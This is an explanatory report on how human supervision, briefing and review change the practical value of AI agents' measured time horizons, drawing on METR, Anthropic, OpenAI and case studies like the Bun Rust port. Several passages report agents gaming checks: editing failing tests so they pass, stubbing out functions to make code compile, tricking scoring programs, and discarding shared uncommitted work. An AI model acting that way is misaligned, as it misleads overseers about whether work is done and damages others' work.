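# How Human Intervention Changes the Effective Time Horizon of AI Agents

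## What a task time horizon measures and where people step in

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a command line, to work through a task over many steps. Researchers often rank agents by their *time horizon*, which is the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. METR, a research nonprofit, published the first time horizons in March 2025 in a paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. The paper's chart of time horizons against model release dates is now one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

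METR measures agents working alone. In ordinary use, people write the brief, answer questions, correct mistakes and check the result, and the horizon includes none of that time. Opinions differ on how much this matters. Some think people interrupt agents more than they need to, and that agents could already do longer tasks than they are given. Others think the need to check and repair agents' work limits how useful a long horizon is. A more modest proposal is to state how much human help went into each published horizon.

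### How METR computes a horizon

METR first builds a set of tasks and times skilled people on them. Most published horizons are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks that METR released in January 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions as the agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. A typical task gets about four human attempts. METR leaves out the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three engineers finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the task's length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes.

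METR then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

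log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time. α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how much its success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, which makes the left side zero and gives t = 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so t is shorter.

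Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, six times each:

| Human time | Successful runs out of 6 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 87% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% |
| 64 hours | 0 | 2% |

With t in hours, the best fit gives α ≈ 1.94 and β ≈ 0.97. The 50% horizon is four hours and the 80% horizon is about an hour and a half. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of nine minutes, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

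The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters to anyone who relies on the work. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original task set but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The lower figure warrants some caution because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. Better results on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

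A 50% success rate can combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same clustering across METR's data. 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. When a supervisor reruns a failed task, the agent will therefore often fail again, and somebody has to find out why.

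The logistic curve is also only a convenient shape and doesn't explain how an agent goes wrong partway through a long task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, compared it with a curve in which the success rate decays exponentially as human time increases, the pattern that a constant error rate would produce. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. A good fit to the horizon data is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of how agents fail.

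### Four quantities that readers confuse

In this hypothetical example, an expert would need four hours to make a change to a company's billing software. An agent works on it for 50 minutes in total, and its longest unbroken stretch is 14 minutes. It stops five times, either because it needs something from a person or because it has finished. People spend two hours and seven minutes on the job. Of these times, only the expert's four hours are on the scale of a time horizon.

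*Human task length* measures difficulty. METR says explicitly that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. *Agent running time* is usually much shorter than human task length, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not publish running times because they vary with the company serving the model and the software around it. *Turn duration* is the clock time from a human input until the agent next stops working. Anthropic has published turn durations for its coding agent, which depend on users' habits and settings as well as the model's ability.

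*Human time spent* is the least often measured of the four, and it can't be derived from a time horizon. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured it. Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a model-training program with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight.

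Adding tasks together also causes confusion. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could split them up. By long tasks, it means work like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

### Current values and their error bars

Time horizons have grown very quickly. The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's January 2026 estimates on the enlarged task set, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

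| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
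| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen toward the bottom because estimating the curve precisely requires failures as well as successes, and the newest models fail on few of the tasks. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein as insisting that the organization was serious when it called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

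On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on press coverage of the update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the original 2025 trend of doubling every seven months. The faster pace is in line with METR's January estimates of a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

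Much of the doubt about these numbers concerns the human times. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When an engineer gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and accounting for such failed attempts raised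 horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers.

Nguyen and Fithian asked whether multiplying a task's human time by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for an AI. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the roughly straight relationship seen so far may not continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the current range ends. The newest models are moving into that longer range.

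The growth rate is thus better supported than the horizon of any one model. Someone deciding whether to hand a two-day job to an agent needs the horizon, which could quite plausibly be off by a factor of two in either direction.

### What the tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. This is fair to both people and agents, but it removes much of what makes paid work slow. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, since its contractors have never seen the project. An engineer who knows the code would often be quicker, so the same horizon is shorter when measured in that engineer's hours. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying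 on an automatic score. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work.

None of the tasks used to calculate the published horizons involves repeated exchanges with a person. This omission matters more as horizons lengthen, because people seldom work for months without talking to a manager or a colleague. If an agent had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace someone who gets regular feedback or someone who gets none, and METR has no tasks that could be used to distinguish the two cases.

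The open-ended tasks in the November update give some idea of how models perform when no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But there are few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

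Companies have begun to publish agents' success rates on the companies' own work, and these are lower than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The 50% time horizon on this work would be a few hours at most, compared with a work week on METR's tasks.

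In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the 80% horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Extrapolations from METR's chart to newer models exceed the company figures by 33 and 41 times.

These figures are not directly comparable. The companies' human times refer to their own kinds of work, while METR's contractors started each task without prior context. Naam says this difference could account for as much as a factor of ten. Real assignments are also sometimes ambiguous or impossible, and Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for that. A colleague could often clear up an ambiguous assignment with a single answer, so part of the gap probably comes from leaving people out, though nobody has measured how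 much.

### One delegated task, from brief to acceptance

The billing change shows where people step in. The company rounds the tax on every invoice line, and the finance department wants to round only the total. An engineer who knows the code could make the change in four hours but gives it to an agent.

The engineer starts with *specification*, spending 25 minutes writing down which invoices the change covers, from what date, which countries keep the old rule and which tests the new code must pass. METR's agents receive this part already written. Eight minutes into the work, the agent stops to ask permission to run a script on a copy of the customer database. The engineer spends two minutes on *approval*, which includes reading the script. Six minutes later, the agent asks whether the new rule applies to credit notes, which the brief did not settle. The engineer doesn't know either and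 asks the finance department, which says it does not. This *clarification* takes ten minutes of people's time.

The engineer has also planned a *check-in*, a point at which a person inspects the work before it continues. During the check-in, the engineer finds that the agent has edited two failing tests so that they pass. The engineer has the agent restore the tests and repair the code, a *correction* that takes 15 minutes, and then leaves for a meeting.

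An hour later, the engineer has to reread the log to work out where things stand. The agent has lost context too, because a model can hold only so much text in its working memory. The software around it has compressed the early part of the session into a summary that omits the answer about credit notes. *Context reloading* means rebuilding the knowledge needed to continue, for the person or for the agent, and here it takes ten minutes. By then the agent has already applied the new rule to the credit notes in the test database. The engineer now has to do *recovery*, which means returning the task to a sound state after an error. Restoring the database, discarding the latest changes and restarting the agent takes 20 minutes.

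Twelve minutes later the agent reports that it has finished. The engineer then spends 45 minutes on the *final review*, reading the changed code and checking a sample of invoices by hand. Skipping this review would be risky. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. An error that passes the review is an *escaped defect*, and here it would put the wrong tax on customers' invoices.

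The whole job takes 127 minutes of people's time, which is the *supervision cost*. The *interventions*, meaning all human input after the agent starts and before it hands over its work, take 57 of those minutes. The brief and the final review take the other 70. An agent that needed no interventions would save the 57 minutes, but someone would still have to write the brief and review the work.

### Nominal and effective horizons

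METR's figures are *nominal horizons*. The agent gets no human help during the task, and the figures don't count human time spent before or after it. A person with work to delegate needs something closer to an *effective horizon*, the longest task, measured in expert time, that people can delegate at the required quality while spending less time than they would doing it themselves. This is a working definition, since no standard one exists, and METR has used the phrase "effective time horizons" for its ordinary estimates.

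Suppose an agent's attempt at a task takes s hours of human supervision and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, a person does the whole task from scratch in t hours. The expected human time is then s + (1 − p)t, so delegation saves time only if s is less than p × t.

The agent in the worked example has a nominal horizon of four hours. A four-hour task allows up to two hours of supervision. A 16-hour task also allows only about two hours, because the agent so rarely succeeds at it, and it would be hard to brief the agent and review two days' work in that time. If supervision takes a third of the task's length, the effective horizon is about six and a half hours, longer than the nominal one. If it takes two thirds, the effective horizon falls to about two and a half hours.

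The calculation assumes that the review catches every failure and that a failed attempt leaves nothing useful. Neither assumption is quite true. A defect that the review misses causes problems later, sometimes for people who had no part in delegating the task. A well-timed correction can rescue an attempt that would otherwise have failed, which raises p but also increases s.

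## The view that people hold agents back more than they need to

Every intervention adds to s, the human time in that calculation. On one view, people intervene more than they need to. They approve steps one at a time because the software prompts them to, and they hand over work in small pieces out of habit or caution. If that is right, the effective horizon could rise considerably without changing the models.

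The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models as agents. Anthropic concluded that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used data from Claude Code, its own coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. It can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end. On the API, it sees only single actions, such as running a command, and cannot reliably link them into sessions, so it analyzed a random sample of 998,481 actions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations. Claude classified the data, and the researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

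Most turns in Claude Code are short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, while the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell slightly after mid-January, when the user base was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

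Anthropic argues that if capability alone were making turns longer, their length would have jumped with each new model. It rose smoothly instead, so other causes must have contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. In that case, October's models could already have handled the longer turns seen in January.

This is fairly weak evidence. People move to a new model gradually, and Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day average, which blurs any jump further. Trust may also grow because the models have improved. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, read the same chart as showing a dip when the user base doubled and a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, which looks more like an effect of capability.

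Turn duration is a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that splits the work among several copies of itself. A median of 45 seconds doesn't show that people cut the agent short, because small requests take little time. Some very long turns may come from agents that are stuck.

A second kind of evidence comes from Anthropic's own employees. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released stronger models in those months, including Claude Opus 4.5, and stronger models need less help. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, whereas the intervention count is an average over all sessions. And the doubling may have started from a low base.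 An agent that went from 20% to 40% would still fail at most of the hardest tasks.

### Experience, defaults and reasons for stopping

Comparisons between users provide the better evidence for the overhang. Claude Code requests approval for every action unless the user changes the settings. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without approval for each action. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

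Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Both groups had access to much the same models, so model limits can't easily explain why newcomers approve so many more steps by hand. The default setting probably explains much of the difference.

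The users with 750 sessions are an unusual group, though. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Data from the public API also suggest that approvals do not closely follow difficulty. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic warns that Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, like sending an email to a customer, so a person could in principle undo most mistakes.

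Claude also sorted 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code by their cause. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
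| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops have little to do with the agent's ability. Credentials and approvals account for 23% of the times Claude stopped, and users could provide most of these before the work begins. Better access to logs and tests would remove some of the requests for diagnostic information. In 19% of interruptions, the person had what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their mind.

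The largest group of interruptions, about a third, is harder to dismiss as unnecessary because people stepped in when the agent lacked technical context or had made a mistake. In Claude Code, people's interruptions and Claude's own stops both became more frequent on harder tasks, but Claude's stops increased faster. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Approvals may mostly reflect settings and habit, but questions and corrections seem to depend at least partly on the task.

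### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined what people contribute to Claude Code sessions, using about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The paper distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

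On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions, occasionally more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

So people have already handed over most of the execution. Planning is harder to hand over because some planning decisions depend on what the user wants. In the billing example, no model could have worked out from the code whether the finance department wanted the new rule to cover credit notes. Even much more capable models would need this kind of human input, although a good brief can provide it before the agent starts.

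The June study also compares users by their expertise in the task, which Claude rated from novice to expert using clues such as how precisely they gave directions and who corrected whom. Novices' prompts set off about five actions each, while experts' set off about 12. If the same model does more than twice as much work per prompt for experts as for novices, something other than the model limits how much it does for novices.

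However, much of that difference comes from what experts work on. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point scale was associated with only 9% more actions per prompt. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

Sessions rated intermediate or higher in expertise also reached verified success more often, 28 to 33% of the time compared with 15% for novices. Verified success means that the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Part of this difference may be circular, since a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Still, the results for sessions that ran into trouble suggest that good interventions matter. Experts brought 15% of those sessions to verified success, and novices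 only 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of them without any code written, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Experts can safely give the agent more freedom partly because they are better at getting it out of trouble.

### Long runs with little supervision

A few very large projects show how far agents can get when people set the work up well. One is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, whose maker has belonged to Anthropic since December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

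Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust. Claude wrote up the results as a guide, and a second document described how the new code should manage memory. Sumner read both, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. The main work ran in about 50 automated loops. In a typical loop, one copy of Claude wrote code, two others checked it for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once.

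Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring these loops and reading their output. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions and left the code to Claude. About two minutes into the translation, agents began running version-control commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes in the files they shared, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile did so by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the reviewing copies of Claude, and the behavior stopped within hours.

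The old test suite, which makes over a million checks, worked on the new version because it was written in a third language. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all platforms and he had confirmed that none were skipped. Nineteen known regressions got through, and the team has since fixed them. Sumner says Claude Code was using the port by June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence supporting this, an unreleased Bun version number in his own installation of Claude Code.

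Even if Sumner worked 16 hours a day throughout, he would have spent 176 hours, or about 3% of the roughly 6,000 hours in the three engineer-years he estimated for the job. This doesn't count the team's repairs after the merge. By the working definition of an effective horizon, this is a very large task to delegate successfully. But Sumner watched the agents closely, and without his early change to their instructions, they might have gone on destroying one another's work.

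Stephen Toub, an engineer, led GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime to Rust, while teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026), although GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer" and a team of agents. The runtime manages sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's coding assistant. The project took about 14.5 weeks, and agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust for about $120,000 in model usage. Toub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

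The team moved the code over in stages while continuing to release new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review. That is about nine a week, averaging over 6,000 lines each. People could often inspect the work, but nobody read all of it. The finished code is about as long as Bun's, but the port took roughly nine times as many days. Frequent review may explain some of the difference, as may the need to keep the product running throughout.

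A project at OpenAI had even more frequent handovers. OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how a team that grew from three engineers to seven built a product of about a million lines of code over five months from August 2025, without writing any of it by hand. OpenAI estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. The engineers specified what they wanted and built the agents' environment and feedback loops. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, and so received a finished piece of work every two or three hours.

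The least supervised of these runs was probably OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model proved in 88 hours that fluid speeds in these equations can grow without limit, even when the outside force is smooth. People chose the targets. The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that the company first tried the model on several of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, and on other hard problems. The system organized the agents into groups that could communicate.

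OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents spend about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The company assigned 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes only after the first group had succeeded. The larger group exchanged 2.7 million messages, far more than any person could have followed. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* reports that the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

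The 88 hours are clock time for a very large team of agents, so they are weak evidence of how long one agent can stay on track. But they show that agents can make good use of several days without a person approving each step.

### What the interruptions may have prevented

All of these projects had features that made it safer to leave the agents alone. A translated program should behave like the original, and tests can compare the two. A proof checker rejects an invalid step regardless of who wrote it, and a failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic's usage data come mostly from programmers and entirely from its own models, and the company has a commercial interest in customers giving those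 models more to do.

A more basic difficulty is that usage data show what happened with human help, not what would have happened without it. Suppose people interrupt 40 of 100 sessions. All 40 succeed, as do 45 of the other 60, so the overall success rate is 85%. If none of the interruptions was necessary, the agent would also have succeeded in 85 sessions alone. If every interruption prevented a failure, it would have succeeded in only 45. The data would be the same in both cases. The version-control problem at Bun would appear in such data as one brief human message in a successful project.

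The comparison with METR's horizons has a similar weakness. Anthropic compared its longest turns, by then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours, but cautioned that the two are not directly comparable. The same model's 80% horizon was under half an hour, so people who needed reliable work also had good reason to give it short tasks, which it might finish in a few minutes.

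Defenders of the overhang can reply that a failure often does little harm. If tests reliably catch bad results, a person loses little time by letting an agent run for an hour and discarding the work if it fails, and may lose more by watching it. This argument is good for jobs like the Bun port, where mistakes are easy to detect and undo, but much weaker where a wrong result can look finished.

The size of any overhang today is also uncertain because the usage data are old. Both of Anthropic's datasets end by April 2026, before Claude Fable 5 was released, and the time horizons METR measures have grown severalfold since the first study. People may have adjusted quickly or fallen further behind.

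An experiment could distinguish excessive caution from useful supervision. A company could give all its new users the same model, turn on auto-approval for a random half, and compare how much of the finished work holds up a month later and how many hours people spent on it between the two groups. Anthropic's two studies can't provide this comparison because they only observed how people chose to work.

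## The view that checking and repair limit what agents are worth

The engineer in the billing example spent 70 minutes on the brief and the final review. A second view of long-horizon agents is that this kind of work determines how much time delegation saves, and that further gains in the agents' ability matter less and less. An agent may finish a week's work overnight, but somebody has to check it and fix any mistakes before anyone can rely on it.

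The argument applies even when agents are good at their work. If an agent gets nine out of ten tasks right and nobody knows which one it got wrong, a person has to check all ten.

### GDPval's three ratios

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared each AI result with a human one without knowing which was which. The timings come from a public subset of 220 tasks, which take an expert 404 minutes on average.

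OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the benchmark, put leading models at roughly 100 times faster than experts. It also cautioned that this counted only the models' running time and left out human oversight. The paper adds some of that time back. Let H be the time an expert needs without AI, M the time the AI needs, R the time an expert needs to review the result, and w the win rate, which stands in for the chance that the result is good enough to use. The three ratios are:

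Naive: H / M

Try once, then fix: H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

Try repeatedly, then fix: H / ((M + R) / w)

In the second case, the expert always waits for the AI and reviews its work, then does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. This is the effective-horizon calculation from earlier with waiting time added. In the third, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. That takes 1/w attempts on average, each costing M + R. (The paper also allows for an expert who gives up after n attempts. The formula above is what remains when n is very large.)

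For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes and w was 39%. The naive ratio is 404 / 4.5, or about 90. Trying once takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Trying repeatedly takes 113.5 / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast.

GPT-5 dates from the summer of 2025, so these results are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the experts on 84.9% of tasks and that Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 80.3%. GPT-5's rate probably also includes ties, since CoinGeek reported that it won or drew 38.8% of the time. The last two rows of the table use the newer rates in the same formulas, with GPT-5's running time and the 2025 review time unchanged.

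| Model | Win rate | Naive | Try once | Try repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| GPT-5.5 (recomputed) | 84.9% | – | 2.3× | 3.0× |
| A perfect model | 100% | – | 3.6× | 3.6× |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the naive speedup ratio fell by nearly three quarters because the better models took longer to run. But over the same period, AI went from slowing experts down to saving them a little time.

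OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of longer projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 percentage points on it, but these formulas require a win rate against experts. Win rates may also be lower on longer projects. In the original GDPval, they were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

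The win rate is a strict test of whether work is usable, because a result can lose to an expert's and still be good enough. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing results, they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If those were the only failures, about 18% of GPT-5's results would have needed redoing, and trying GPT-5 once would have been about 2.2 times faster.

The review time is also uncertain. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to compare results on a task they were grading for the first time, and someone who had commissioned the work might need less. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that experts would improve their instructions after a failed attempt and get quicker at reviewing. Other simplifications favor the AI. Repeated attempts help less than the formula implies if an agent's runs at the same task mostly succeed or fail together, as Nguyen and Fithian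 found on METR's tasks. Both formulas assume that the review catches every bad result, and neither accounts for the harm from a catastrophic mistake.

### The ceiling on speedup

Even a perfect model gets only to 3.6 in the table because the expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, states the general rule. If a task takes H minutes without AI, and a person spends P minutes specifying it, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking, the speedup can't exceed

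H / (P + L + V)

This formula doesn't include the quality of the AI. In computer design, the same rule is called Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole.

Lijo, an independent researcher, questions the assumption that an expert must redo every failed result from scratch. Some failures need only a small repair. If repairs took no time, GPT-5's speedup would reach the ceiling of 3.56, so its true value lies between 1.12 and 3.56.

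At GPT-5.5's win rate, making the model perfect would raise the try-once speedup from 2.3 to 3.6. Halving the review time would raise it to 3.4 with the same model. Two years earlier, faster review would have made little difference with a model that failed seven times in eight.

GDPval's ceiling is too high for most jobs because its tasks come with their full context already written down, which makes P zero. If an expert needed half an hour to write the brief, the ceiling would fall to 2.8. In the billing example, 70 minutes of specification and review limit the saving in human time to a factor of 3.4, even if the engineer does something else while the agent works. Running more agents at once doesn't raise that limit if a person has to review everything they produce.

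A longer time horizon lets people delegate a wider range of tasks, but it doesn't raise the maximum speedup on each one. If checking takes a quarter as long as a person would need to do the task, delegation can make the work at most four times faster, whether the task is an hour long or a month long. The maximum was much higher for the Bun port because automated tests did most of the checking.

### How much checking is worth doing

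The ceiling is based on a fixed checking time, but people choose how carefully to check. In Lijo's example, two analysts each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings it is based on, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skims it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst's measured time saving is larger, but somebody else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

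Lijo models how long a sensible person would check a draft that has a serious defect with probability q. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each further minute of checking adds less to that chance than the last. A defect takes f minutes to repair if the checker finds it, but takes up c minutes later if the checker misses it.

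The model makes some strong simplifications. A draft has at most one defect that matters, and every repair works. The checker knows q, decides in advance how long to check, and wants to minimize everyone's total time, including any time other people lose to an escaped defect.

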